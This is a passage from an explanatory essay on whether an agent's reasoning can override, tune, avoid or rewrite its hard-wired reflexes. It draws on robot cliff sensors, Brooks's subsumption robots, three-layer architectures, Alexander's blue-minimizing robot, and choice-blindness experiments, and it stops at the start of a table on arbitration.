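# Can reflective reasoning govern an agent's hard-wired reflexes?

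## What the question asks

Animals and many robots have reflexes, which are mechanisms that respond to a stimulus quickly and without using the agent's goals or plans. Some of these agents also reason about what to do, and people can reason about their own goals, motives and reflexes. The question is whether, and to what extent, such reasoning can govern the reflexes. It is an old question in philosophy and physiology and a practical one in robotics.

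### A robot and a grating

A small wheeled robot might have a sensor under its front edge that detects drops. When the sensor registers a drop, a fixed routine reverses the robot. The robot also has a planner, a program that compares the predicted results of routes on a map and picks the best one. On one trip, the planner picks a route across a metal floor grating. The map marks the grating as safe, and the bars would easily carry the robot. But the sensor registers the grating as a drop. The robot drives up to it, reverses, receives the same forward command from the planner, and reverses again.

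Robots much like this one are on sale. iRobot Education's *Reflexes* describes a cliff reflex in the Create 3, an educational robot from the company iRobot. The reflex moves the robot away from a drop as soon as it detects one and continues until the robot is clear. The software documented in ROS's *kobuki_safety_controller* makes another small robot, the Kobuki, back away from a drop. The false alarm also happens in real robots. In techyes' *Roomba rug dark pattern cliff edge why problem*, the iRobot scientist Ben Kehoe explains that the company's Roomba vacuum cleaners shine a small lamp at the floor and use a light detector to pick up the reflection. They treat a missing reflection as a cliff, so black carpet, which reflects too little light, triggers a false alarm. A grating can apparently do the same because it is mostly holes. One owner, posting in the forum thread *Vacuum cliff sensor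 bypass*, had to "physically maim" the sensors of an old Roomba because of a dark floor and heater grates.

The planner can also be wrong. If someone has removed the grating for cleaning since the last map update, the sensor is right and the plan would send the robot down a hole.

### Reflexes, habits, urges and reasoning

Scientists do not agree on the definition of a reflex. At a 1998 conference, five physiologists held a workshop to settle the meanings of "reflex" and "voluntary". They could not agree, and published five separate analyses (Prochazka et al., 2000). François Clarac wanted to keep "reflex" for the simplest fast reactions, which run through one or a few connections between nerve cells. Gerald Loeb proposed that a reflex is a triggered response that the subject cannot voluntarily modify while it is running, though the subject may well have modified it beforehand.

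Loeb's definition is useful in the laboratory, but it answers part of the present question by stipulation, because a response that someone could stop midway would not count as a reflex. It is better here to define a reflex by how it works, as a reactive subsystem that maps a stimulus to a response quickly and without using the agent's goals or plans. This definition leaves open whether anything else in the agent can interfere with a reflex.

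A reflex is hard-wired if it comes from genes or a designer rather than from learning. A habit is also automatic, but it is learned. A rat that has pressed a lever for food often enough will keep pressing when it is full, and a driver thinking about work can arrive home with no memory of the route. The difference matters for governing because a habit grew out of the agent's own choices and rewards, so more learning of the same kind has a fair chance of replacing it, whereas a hard-wired reflex has no such history in the individual. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, though. Loeb surgically changed the action of certain ankle muscles in animals that were just developing their gait, and found that the skin reflexes of the two limbs came to differ, roughly in proportion to how much of the surgical change persisted. He concluded that the spinal cord in effect learns at least some low-level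 reflexes.

Urges also differ from reflexes. An urge is a felt pressure to act, such as the tickle before a cough, and it leaves at least a little time before the act. In his part of the 2000 debate, John Rothwell points out that patients with Tourette's syndrome can hold back their tics for short periods by an effort of will, after which the urge becomes uncontrollable and a burst of tics usually follows. Someone holding back a tic is aware of the urge and can weigh it against other things, whereas a reflex produces its response without any such weighing.

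Deliberation means comparing possible actions by their predicted results before acting. The robot's planner deliberates when it compares the route over the grating with a longer one around it. Reflective reasoning is deliberation that also covers the agent's own goals, motives and mechanisms, which an ordinary route planner doesn't consider. To reason reflectively, the robot would need a model of itself that included its cliff reflex, so that it could predict that the sensor will misread the grating and that the reflex will then spoil the plan. People have such models of themselves, though incomplete ones.

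### Four ways of governing

"Govern" covers at least four different things.

Overriding a reflex means blocking or replacing the response at the moment the stimulus triggers it. A patient who keeps an eye open as an eye drop falls towards it is at least partly overriding a blink. The robot's planner would override the cliff reflex if its forward command reached the wheels instead of the reflex's reverse command while the sensor still detected a drop.

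Tuning changes the reflex's threshold, strength or target before any trigger arrives. Someone who hooks their fingers together and pulls just before the doctor's hammer lands will show a larger knee jerk, and physiologists have known since the 1880s that this reflex varies with how a person has prepared to move. Before crossing the grating, the robot could lower the amount of reflected light its sensor needs to register a floor, then restore the old setting on the far side.

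In trigger avoidance, the agent leaves the reflex unchanged and avoids the stimulus. People who gag easily learn not to push the toothbrush too far back, and the robot takes the longer route. The agent's reasoning determines whether the reflex fires, but some readers may hesitate to call this governing, since the reflex keeps its full power and the agent has to go out of its way.

Rewriting makes a lasting change to the mechanism itself or removes it. The clearest human case involves the H-reflex, a muscle twitch that corresponds to the knee jerk and that physiologists produce by stimulating a nerve electrically. Training with rewards can change its size in the long term, though Loeb notes that such changes take a lot of feedback and practice. For the robot, rewriting might mean adding code that checks the map before reversing, though the Roomba owner with the heater grates used force instead.

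Tuning and rewriting can be hard to tell apart. Switching the cliff reflex off for ten seconds is an extreme form of tuning, because the mechanism stays intact and starts working again, but switching it off permanently amounts to rewriting it.

The answer may differ between overriding a reflex while it is running and tuning it in advance, even in a single machine. On the Create 3 robot, a forward command sent while the cliff reflex is running has no effect because, according to iRobot Education, reflexes temporarily override any command from the user. The same documentation lists a software setting that turns the cliff reflex off in advance, so tuning is easy. KIPR's *Professional Development Workshop* (2024), a set of slides from an educational robotics organisation, tells participants to turn off all the reflexes while setting up the robot. The participants do the reasoning in that case,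 but a planner could change the same setting if its programmer allowed it to.

People's control over their reflexes is just as uneven. A person may be unable to stop a knee jerk once the hammer has landed, but still be able to enlarge it beforehand, move the leg out of reach, or alter the reflex over months of training. Two theorists can therefore appear to contradict each other when one means overriding a reflex and the other means tuning it.

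### What governing requires

Whichever way it works, reasoning can govern a reflex only if it has enough time, information about the reflex, a causal path to it, and a rule that gives reasoning authority over the reflex.

According to iRobot Education's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides*, the Create 3 robot normally drives no faster than 0.306 metres per second, because a faster robot may not be able to stop in time when it detects a cliff. If a planner takes one second to reconsider its route, the robot rolls about 31 centimetres at that speed, or 46 centimetres at the 0.460 metres per second it can reach with the safety features off. The planner faces this deadline when it overrides the reflex, but it can tune the reflex or choose a detour while the robot is still at the other end of the corridor.

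To reason about a reflex, an agent needs to know what triggers it and whether it has just fired. The Create 3 provides the second kind of information by publishing a message for each hazard it detects. iRobot Education's *Hazards Detection* specifies that the message records the time of the detection and the location of the sensor. Without these messages, a planner would register only that the robot kept failing to advance. People often lack this kind of information about their own bodies. When someone raises an arm, muscles in the back tighten to keep the body balanced, and Prochazka reports that subjects are unaware of this unless an experimenter prompts them. They also cannot suppress the tightening without suppressing the arm movement.

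An agent can have complete information about a reflex and still lack a direct causal path to it. Prochazka describes a patient with damage to the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and to a region near the front of the right half. The patient's left hand grasped at things on its own. He knew what it was doing but could stop it only indirectly, by shouting "let go". Similarly, if a robot's sensor were wired directly to its motors, with no software in between, even the best-informed planner could influence the reflex only by an indirect route.

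Which subsystem has authority over the others depends more on the agent's design than on the subsystems' abilities. When subsystems issue incompatible commands, the architecture needs a rule for choosing between them, which roboticists call arbitration. The Create 3 ranks reflexes above the user's commands. It also restores its safety features, including the speed limit, whenever it runs a built-in autonomous behaviour, even if the user has switched those features off. An architecture can instead let a higher layer decide. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, the philosopher and AI researcher Sloman (2008) describes fast, always-active detectors, which he calls alarms, that can interrupt the rest of the agent. In his design, meta-management decides when alarms may interrupt. Meta-management is his and Luc Beaudoin's term for the part of an agent that monitors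 and controls the agent's internal processes.

Override is the most demanding of the four ways because the agent must meet every requirement at once, before the reflex ends. Trigger avoidance requires only that the agent know what triggers the reflex and be able to avoid it, without a path into the reflex or authority over it. Tuning and rewriting require both a path and authority, but the agent can usually do them when the reflex isn't active.

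### Why agents have reflexes at all

Designers build in the cliff sensor's reflex mainly because it is fast, even though only the planner can tell a grating from a staircase. In rodents, a sudden loud noise starts the startle reflex within 6 to 10 milliseconds, through a short chain of connections in the brainstem. The textbook section *Hierarchical Control* calls sending everything an agent perceives through a single reasoning engine "a bad architecture for intelligent systems", because slow reasoning about distant goals cannot keep up with tasks such as avoiding obstacles. It proposes a stack of layers instead, in which the lower ones run faster and look less far ahead. In its example of a delivery robot with one whisker, the top layer keeps a list of places to visit, and the layer beneath it steers towards the next place unless the whisker is touching something, in which case it turns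 left.

That rule also shows how little information a reflex can need, since it uses a single bit about obstacles, on or off, and no map. The Roomba's lamp and light detector are cheap, and Kehoe traces the trouble with black carpet to the need to keep costs down. Keeping a reflex simple can also save design effort. Sloman argues that one mechanism built to handle every circumstance becomes very complex, and that it is often simpler to add a second mechanism to monitor and adjust the first.

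The remaining reason is that an agent can learn by trial and error only if it survives its errors. An animal that had to learn from experience which shapes in the grass are predators might die at its first mistake, and a robot that had to learn about stairs by falling down them might not last much longer. A hard-wired reflex works the first time it is needed because evolution or an engineer has already shaped the response.

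Relying on fast pattern matching makes alarms crude. Sloman notes that they can fire when nothing is wrong and fail to fire when something is, and that neither evolution nor human designers can foresee every change in the environment. The grating is a small example of such a failure.

### Five views and three disputed questions

Five views compete over what reasoning can do about mechanisms of this kind, or should do.

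- Reasoning only observes and explains: the reflex has already acted, and reasoning supplies an account of it afterwards.
- Reasoning governs by setting reflexes up, choosing their thresholds, priorities and circumstances before anything triggers them.
- Reflexes should have the last word, at least where a mistake would be fatal, because reasoning makes mistakes too.
- A reflective agent makes its reflexes its own by examining them in the light of its goals, endorsing some and changing others.
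- Reason and reflex are parts of one mechanism, so there is no separate governor and nothing separate for it to govern.

These views differ on three questions. Is reasoning fast enough to intervene once a reflex has started? Which reflexes can an agent's higher processes change? Would an agent that could rewrite its reflexes at will choose to keep them? Physiologists and engineers can study the first two by measurement. The third depends more on theory, since no known agent can rewrite all of its reflexes at will.

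## The view that reasoning only observes and explains

On this view, an agent's reflexes and routines produce its behaviour, and its reasoning only explains that behaviour afterwards. The explanation may be sincere and even correct, but it has no effect on what the agent does. The case for the view draws on a thought experiment about a robot, real robots that work without a central planner, and experiments in which people explain choices they never made.

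### A robot that shoots at blue things

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Scott Alexander, 2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. The robot moves forward a set distance, then sweeps the camera across the scene, averaging the colour of the pixels. If the blue component at any spot passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser there, and carries on. The firing routine is a hard-wired reflex. Someone who watched the robot destroy one blue object after another would probably think its goal was to rid the world of blue.

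Alexander then adds a side module with human-level intelligence. The module has no access to the robot's code and can learn about the robot only by watching it, so it may well reach the same conclusion as the onlooker. Next he puts the robot in a room with a grey projector, which casts a hologram of a blue object five metres ahead. On every visit, the robot ignores the projector and fires through the hologram. An agent that really wanted less blue in the world would destroy the projector. Teaching the module how holograms work makes no difference, because the program still makes the robot fire at whatever registers as blue.

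In the last variation, someone fits the camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot starts shooting yellow things, and neither resists the lens nor corrects for it. The module understands exactly what has gone wrong. Alexander suggests that if it had come to see destroying blue things as its mission, it would be ashamed and wonder why it could no longer summon the will to do so. He has it consult several advisers. One says it only pretends to care about blue to impress allies, another says it contains two agents with different favourite targets, and another says it needs to learn techniques for staying focused.

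Alexander thinks each adviser is partly right, but that the mistake began when the onlooker first credited the robot with a goal. "The robot is a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", he concludes. A utility-maximizer picks the action that leads to the results it values most, whereas this robot just runs its program. The people who commissioned it may have wanted to destroy blue things, but the code does not contain that goal.

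His argument about goals is persuasive. A mechanism can look goal-directed in ordinary surroundings without representing the goal, and this becomes clear in unusual surroundings. The robot's cliff reflex looks like a wish to stay off the stairs, but a black carpet triggers it too, even though there is no drop.

But the module's helplessness comes from an assumption that nothing it thinks can affect the wheels, the camera or the laser. Alexander doesn't state this, but the story depends on it. A single wire to the wheels would let the module steer clear of the projector room, and a wire to the laser's power switch would let it override the reflex. The example therefore can't show that human reasoning is cut off in the same way. The module's ignorance of the code matters much less, because after a few visits it could work out that blue light sets off the laser, and that would be enough for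 trigger avoidance if it could steer.

### Replies to the example

Some commenters on the post disputed the argument about goals. One, drawing on control theory, argued that the robot does have a goal, which is to keep the number of blue objects at zero, just as a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at a set temperature. On this view, a hologram can make the robot fail just as a candle beside the sensor can make the thermostat fail, but neither failure shows that the goal is absent. Alexander replied that he expects more of a goal. A robot that truly aimed to kill terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because otherwise more terrorists would survive. The blue-shooting robot does nothing similar about the lens.

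Another commenter asked why the intelligent module should care about blue. If the robot's program replaced someone's motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends out commands for movement, that person would conclude that they had lost control of their body, not that they now cared about blue. On this reply, the module is the agent, and the firing routine is something that happens to it.

Alexander doubted that people would notice the loss. He wrote that when a surgeon stimulates the motor cortex and a patient's arm moves, the patient often explains the movement by an itch or an uncomfortable position. He gave no source for this, and another commenter pointed out that a knee jerk feels different, since people experience the kick as outside their control and don't claim to have chosen it.

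One commenter replied that it makes little sense to search the robot's behaviour for what it "actually wants", since the robot has no interest in the question. People are interested, the commenter argued, because they have "additional structure that this robot lacks". One can ask that structure directly what the person wants, instead of inferring it from what they do on autopilot, and the person may reject a preference that their behaviour seems to reveal.

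Someone then imagined a robot that answers such questions thoughtfully, asking for a wiser version of itself to decide what it wants, and then goes straight back to shooting at blue. So a considered preference has to influence behaviour before it can govern anything. A patient's preference has that kind of influence when they warn the dentist about a strong gag reflex so that the dentist can work around it.

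### Brooks's robots

Alexander's robot is imaginary, but in the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built real ones that worked without a central reasoner. Most roboticists at the time arranged a robot's control system as a chain in which sensors fed a model of the world, a planner used the model to choose actions, and another program carried them out. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divided the work by behaviour instead. The lowest layer avoids contact with objects, the next wanders, and the third explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. Brooks debugged each layer as part of a complete working robot before adding the next, and he left the finished layers unaltered. He called this a subsumption architecture.

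Each layer consists of small modules that run in parallel and send messages along fixed wires, with no shared memory and no central controller. In the lowest layer, one module turns the readings from twelve sonars into a map of nearby obstacles, and a second halts the robot if something is directly ahead. A third treats each obstacle as a force pushing the robot away and adds up the forces. When the total is large enough, a "runaway" module turns the robot and drives it away. With only this layer running, the robot found an open space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through doorways.

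A higher layer can interfere with a lower one by inhibition or suppression. Inhibition blocks the messages leaving a module for a fixed time. Suppression blocks the messages about to enter a module and replaces them with the higher layer's message. In the wandering layer, for example, one module picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and another adjusts that heading to avoid obstacles. The resulting command suppresses the lower layer's runaway command. The lower layer keeps running, and its own command goes through if the higher layer doesn't produce one in time.

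Suppression is a clear case of override, since a higher layer replaces the reflex's response while the obstacle is still there. But no layer that Brooks had running reasoned about goals. A layer can be "higher" in the wiring without being able to reason. The override is also selective, since in the wiring Brooks describes, the upper layers replace the runaway command but not the emergency halt.

His robot could even get out of a deadlock similar to the one at the grating. Faulty sonar readings sometimes made it choose a destination behind a wall. The pull of the destination and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out, so the robot stood still. A module that detected idleness then started a search for a new destination. This module monitors the robot's own state, which is a small step towards meta-management, but it follows a fixed rule and has no information about why the robot stopped.

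### Brooks's case against planners

In 1986 Brooks still proposed that later layers of a robot's control system would plan routes, reason about objects and change plans according to how objects behave, though he had built only the first two layers and part of the third. A year later he rejected planners altogether. *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do Next* (Brooks, 1987) argues that a plan helps a designer or an observer describe a robot but is of no use to the robot itself.

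The argument begins with a planner that issues the command to move from A to B and leaves the details to a program below it. That program may be another planner, which works out a path around the furniture. Below that there may be a planner for accelerating the motors, and one could imagine another for the electric currents. At some level, though, a program acts without planning. Since the choice of level is arbitrary, Brooks saw no reason not to move it upwards until no planners were left.

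He gave examples of this from robotics. A robot arm can fit a peg into a tight hole by tilting it and sliding it across the surface until its lowest corner drops in, even though no program has the peg's exact position. Marc Raibert's running robots regulate their hopping height, forward speed and body attitude separately, and never plan where a foot will land.

Brooks also distrusted the intuition that people act by making plans and carrying them out. In one of his fables, neuroscientists who know that a computer compiles, links and loads programs search its circuits for the area responsible for each step. After many years they have found almost nothing. The three steps are real, but they don't correspond to three parts of the machine. Alexander makes a similar point about goals. An observer can have a good description of what a system achieves and wrongly expect to find the same description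 inside it. By the time of *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks had given up the distinction between central and peripheral systems and described his robots as sets of parallel activities that each deal with the world directly.

I think the argument about levels proves less than Brooks wanted. Planning must stop somewhere, but a bottom level that works without plans doesn't make the planner at the top dispensable. His peg example even counts against him. He says a "planner" (his quotation marks) must first arrange things so that simple pushing will succeed, so someone or something still plans, only earlier.

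Brooks wanted to settle the matter by building both kinds of robot and seeing which worked better. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) reports mixed results. Robots with subsumption architectures were soon moving quickly around laboratories while the other kind were still computing plans. The most advanced subsumption robot, Herbert, was built to find and fetch soda cans in an office, but Gat found no record of it completing the whole task flawlessly. When he wrote, no later subsumption robot had matched Herbert. He also quotes Hartley's complaint that low layers sometimes ought to override high ones. Several groups responded with three-layer architectures, which put a slow planner back above the fast reactions.

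Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, still considered Brooks's approach promising for intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones. Brooks's robots are good evidence that much competent behaviour needs no reasoning. But they can't show whether reasoning could govern that behaviour, because he built them without any.

### Explanations that people invent

Experimenters can sometimes compare people's explanations of their own behavior with the real causes. They have done this with split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy. In a 1970s experiment, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of such a patient's brain and a snow scene to the right half. They then asked him to point to matching pictures, and he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When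 they asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had produced this explanation without any information about the snow.

Psychologists call this confabulation, a false explanation that the speaker believes. The patient is about as close as a person comes to Alexander's side module, but only because surgery cut the connection.

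Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made a similar claim about people with intact brains. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked for a reason, people consult a general theory about what usually causes such behaviour, and they are right when the theory happens to fit.

One of the studies they reviewed, by Valins and Ray, involved people who were afraid of snakes. The subjects watched slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The beat sped up at slides that announced an electric shock and stayed level at pictures of snakes. Afterwards these subjects went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sounds were meaningless. But when the experimenters asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers showed no change.

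Zimbardo and colleagues persuaded people to sit through a second round of electric shocks during a learning task. Those given a poor reason showed a weaker skin response, a bodily sign of arousal, and learned better than those given a good one, but they didn't report significantly less pain. Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. The people came to agree with what they had written, then wrongly reported that they had held the same opinion a week earlier.

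Nisbett and Wilson also ran their own experiments, which Alexander summarises in *The Limits of Introspection*, writing as Yvain. Shoppers judging a row of garments chose the rightmost one four times as often as the leftmost. They justified their choices by the fabric and similar qualities. None mentioned position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and argues that their data don't withstand an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues from which subjects guess what an experimenter expects. A commenter on Alexander's summary also pointed out that a difference between two groups doesn't show which individuals the manipulation affected, so a subject who denies any effect may be telling the truth.

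### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) got around that difficulty by changing the outcome of individual participants' choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

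The researchers excluded two participants who had seen through a badly performed trick, leaving 354 switched trials. Participants noticed 46 of these switches (13%) at the time, and no more than 27% even when they had unlimited time to choose and the faces were less similar. They detected at most 26% of all switches, including those they identified only in the interview afterwards. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice such a switch if someone tried it.

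Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between the reasons people gave for real choices and for switched ones. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had, so those features can't have been the reason for the original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had actually picked, such as a smile when the photo they were holding showed a solemn face, so at least some participants retained a trace of their original choice.

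In an earlier computer version with men's faces, the researchers tracked eye movements and confirmed that participants looked at the pictures both before and after choosing, yet they detected only 37% of the switches. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with jam and tea. Shoppers chose between two samples, then tried their choice again after the researchers had secretly swapped the contents. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or between teas that smelled of mango and of Pernod. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that the effect persists in later experiments that take attention, engagement and social pressure into account.

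### From poor self-knowledge to lack of control

These experiments make it hard to trust people's explanations of their own choices, but they don't show that the reasoning behind those explanations has no influence on behaviour, as the view requires. The participants pointed at the faces they preferred, and their mistake was not noticing that the experimenter had then switched them. Even that mistake depended on the situation, because Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the switches immediately if they had been asked to look for them.

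The snake experiment suggests otherwise, because a false belief about their own heartbeat changed how close people would go to a boa constrictor. Nisbett and Wilson themselves describe a complicated cognitive process in such studies, which starts with instructions and the subject's appraisal of the situation and ends in changed behaviour and bodily reactions. The subjects couldn't report this influence. The experiment falls short of showing reflective government, since nobody in it set out to reduce their own fear. But it does suggest that there is a path from beliefs to fearful behaviour, which Alexander's module lacks.

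Judging a face is also different from kicking when a doctor's hammer hits the knee. Nisbett and Wilson predict accurate reports when the stimulus is easy to notice and is a plausible cause of the response. The hammer is both, so by their theory people should be right about why the leg moved. Evidence that people misunderstand their preferences for jam therefore doesn't automatically apply to their reflexes.

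Poor self-knowledge can still leave an agent with less control. Someone who blames the wrong food for a fit of coughing will avoid that food instead of the one that caused it. But people can also learn what sets off a reflex without introspection, by watching themselves as they would watch anyone else, keeping a record of what happened, or asking a doctor.

To rule out control, defenders of this view would have to show that reasoning makes no difference even when it has enough time, the relevant information and a path to the body. The view is most plausible for the instant after a reflex is triggered, when a conscious veto may come too late, and much less plausible for what people do beforehand, such as moving a leg out of reach of a reflex hammer.

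## The view that reasoning governs by setting reflexes up

On this view, an agent uses reasoning before a stimulus arrives to set which reflexes are active, how sensitive they are and what they are aimed at. The reflexes then run on their own. Defenders of the view can accept that a conscious veto often comes too late, because their account depends on tuning reflexes in advance rather than overriding them.

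The best evidence for this view is the three-layer robots that followed Brooks's. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp (1995), in *Issues on building software for hardware agents*, reported that the small community applying artificial intelligence to robots was converging, to their surprise, on this design.

### Three layers

Gat traces the earliest description of this design to James Firby's 1989 thesis. Gat built his own version, ATLANTIS, at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. Another version, called 3T, uses Firby's software for its middle layer. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, by Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, describes several robots that run on 3T. Gat calls the layers the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator.

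The controller contains the reflexes. It connects sensors to motors through feedback loops and holds a library of short, hand-coded routines, such as following a wall, passing through a doorway, or moving towards a point while avoiding obstacles. A signal from outside the controller determines which routines run. Each pass through a routine has to finish within a short, fixed time.

The sequencer selects the routines and supplies their parameters, such as the heading to follow. It can respond to surprises, but it doesn't search through possible futures, because searching takes too long. The deliberator does that searching to plan routes and schedules, and the sequencer may switch routines several times before a plan is ready.

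Gat argues for three layers, rather than two or five, on the grounds that they differ in what they store. The controller stores almost nothing, and what it does store expires quickly, so an error in it can't last long. The sequencer stores a record of the past, such as which doors the robot has already tried. The deliberator stores predictions. Stored information can stop matching the world, and predictions are especially prone to this, so it makes sense not to let them control the motors directly. But a robot that stored nothing would depend entirely on its current sensor readings. Sonar pulses can glance off a smooth wall without returning, and a purely reactive robot may then drive into a wall it had detected a moment earlier.

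The controller mostly sends signals of failure to the higher layers. Gat accepts that routines will sometimes fail, but wants them to detect almost every failure so that a higher layer can try something else. He calls this cognizant failure. His robot Alfred followed walls by sonar and stopped if it travelled more than two metres without a valid reading. In 3T, special routines called events notify the sequencer when a particular condition holds. The robot at the grating needs something similar, so that its planner stops repeating a command that keeps failing.

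The upper layers activate reflexes and set their parameters. In an example from Bonasso and colleagues, a repair robot has to attach itself to the hull of a spacecraft, and neither its planner nor its sequencer computes motor commands. The planner specifies only which site to visit. If the hull contains iron, the sequencer activates the routines for approaching the site and attaching magnetically, and otherwise it activates the ones for gripping. Then it waits for an event signaling that the robot has docked.

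The robot Alfred used the whole arrangement at a 1993 contest, where it had to deliver coffee in a maze. It had a complete map but no information about its position. The controller followed walls, the sequencer recorded the order of left and right turns, and the deliberator compared that order with the map until only one position fitted. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although someone had to tell it when the coffeepot was near because it had no sensor that could detect one.

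One routine was always running in Alfred. It made the robot back up if it hit something while moving forward, stop if an obstacle was very close, and slow down if one was a little further away. Another routine steered away from obstacles on the left or right, but it didn't turn when one was straight ahead. The controller had no information for choosing a side, so Gat left that choice to the sequencer.

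### Plans as advice

Gat (1992), in *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture*, adopts Philip Agre and David Chapman's proposal that a plan should guide action without controlling it. Older robots executed a plan step by step, much as a computer executes a program. In ATLANTIS, by contrast, the sequencer starts the deliberator, can stop it early, and puts its results in a database to consult when they are useful.

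His main reason is speed. If the motors had to wait for the planner, a slow planner would slow the robot. Jonathan Connell's SSS, a similar architecture from the same years, put its planning layer inside the control loop, so it needed a special table of prepared responses to bypass that layer in an emergency. ATLANTIS keeps the deliberator outside the loop, where it can take as long as it needs.

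Gat tested ATLANTIS on Robbie, a large outdoor vehicle for developing Mars rovers. Robbie drove about forty metres at two metres a minute, and recalculated its direction roughly three times a minute, or once every 67 centimetres. It had three goals and no map. After it reached the first, its cameras picked up obstacles on the way to the second that made the third easier to reach next. The deliberator, running in the background, generated advice to switch goals, and the sequencer redirected the robot.

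Gat then gave a simulated version of the rover harder tasks, including collecting rock samples, photographing roaming Martians and keeping itself fuelled. In one run the planner calculated that the rover did not have enough fuel to collect the red rocks and get home, so it advised refuelling first. On the way back the rover met an obstacle that its vision system had missed, and detoured around it without needing the planner. The system ran for more than twenty hours in total, including one stretch of eight hours.

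According to Gat, the robot still works if someone removes the deliberator. He counts this as a strength, since a fault in the deliberator doesn't disable everything below it. But it also raises a doubt about how much the deliberator governs. In the rover's case, the deliberator changed the order of the goals and sent the vehicle home for fuel. That did influence what the reflexes worked towards, but not how they worked.

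The record of 3T strengthens the doubt. Bonasso and colleagues describe a robot that searched a laboratory for people in shirts of a given colour, and another, Chip, that picked up hundreds of pieces of rubbish over many trials. Both used only the two lower layers. These robots are good evidence that a higher layer can govern reflexes by setting them up, but that layer was often a library of procedures written by people, with no planning involved. Where a planner did take part, it reasoned about routes and fuel, not about whether the robot's goals or reflexes were good ones to have, so these robots deliberate without reasoning reflectively.

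### Targets and gains

Control theory, the mathematics of feedback, gives the view an exact form. A simple feedback reflex computes

u = k(r − y)

where y is a measurement, r is the target value for it, k is the gain, which sets how strongly the reflex responds to an error, and u is the command that goes to the motors. The higher level sets r or k and never issues u.

Suppose a robot has a reflex that keeps it half a metre from a wall. It has drifted to 0.4 metres, and the reflex's gain is 2 per second. The reflex computes 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2, so the robot moves away from the wall at 0.2 metres per second. To get the robot through a narrow gap, the planner then changes the target to 0.3 metres. On its next pass the reflex computes 2 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.2, and the robot moves towards the wall. If someone bumps into the robot a moment later, the reflex returns it to the new target, possibly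 before the planner has registered the bump.

The strongest argument for setting reflexes up is that a planner that only sets a reflex's target has to be right only when the purpose changes. To override a reflex that issues a hundred commands a second, the planner would have to produce a hundred correct commands a second of its own. *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* describes the same relation from the higher layer's perspective, with each layer treating everything beneath it as a "virtual body" that takes commands and returns perceptions.

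Choosing the gain, k, takes more care than choosing the target. Setting k to zero switches the reflex off. Setting it too high can make the reflex harmful, because a real controller works in steps and always acts on a slightly old measurement. If the time between steps is Δt, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − kΔt. With a gain of 2 per second and steps of a tenth of a second, that factor is 0.8, so an error of 10 centimetres shrinks to 8, then 6.4. With a gain of 25 per second and the same steps, the factor is −1.5. The same error becomes 15 centimetres on the other side, then 22.5 on the first side, and the robot swings more and more widely until it hits something. In this simple case, the reflex settles only if kΔt is between 0 and 2.

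So a planner that tried only to strengthen a reflex could ruin it. The planner needs either a model of how the reflex behaves or a safe range that a designer has fixed in advance. The higher level can also change only what the designer has made adjustable, so reasoning cannot change r if its value is burned into a chip.

A cliff reflex is cruder than this formula, but its threshold serves a similar function to the target, and a planner can govern the reflex by setting it in the same way. In people, hooking the fingers together before a knee-jerk test works more like a change of gain.

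### The supervisory system in people

In *Attention to Action* (1986), the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed a similar structure for human action. In their theory, people store routines, called schemas, for familiar actions such as pouring from a jug or changing gear. Sights, sounds and other schemas can activate a schema. Active schemas inhibit competing ones, and the strongest takes control of the movement. They think this process, which they call contention scheduling, is enough for most routine behaviour.

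People need a second mechanism, the supervisory attentional system, when routine isn't enough, such as when they plan, correct mistakes, carry out unfamiliar actions, cope with danger or resist a strong habit or temptation. It adds activation to some schemas and takes it away from others, without sending commands to the muscles, and the competition then proceeds as usual. Someone who means to stop at the shop on the way home has to strengthen the schema for an unusual turning. If their attention wanders before the junction, the schema for the usual route wins and they drive straight home.

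Shallice looked for support for the theory in patients with damage to the frontal lobes. The neurologist François Lhermitte had found that some of them pick up and use whatever is in front of them, such as pouring water into a glass or putting on a pair of spectacles, though nobody has asked them to. The theory predicts this behaviour if the supervisory system fails and contention scheduling carries on alone. These patients resemble ATLANTIS without its deliberator: their routines still work, but their surroundings determine which ones run.

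Pouring water is a learned routine, so the patients are better evidence about the control of habits than about the control of hard-wired reflexes. The theory also did not explain much about how the supervisor works. To add activation to the right schema, the supervisor must somehow identify it, and how it does so is a large part of what the theory set out to explain.

### Arbitration at the grating

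Even a well-prepared agent will sometimes have a plan that conflicts with a reflex, and the architecture then needs a rule for choosing between them. The possible rules differ more than they might seem to, as the example of the robot at the grating shows. The table covers the case where the map is right and the case where someone has removed the grating.

| Rule | Grating in place | Grating missing |
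|---|---|---|
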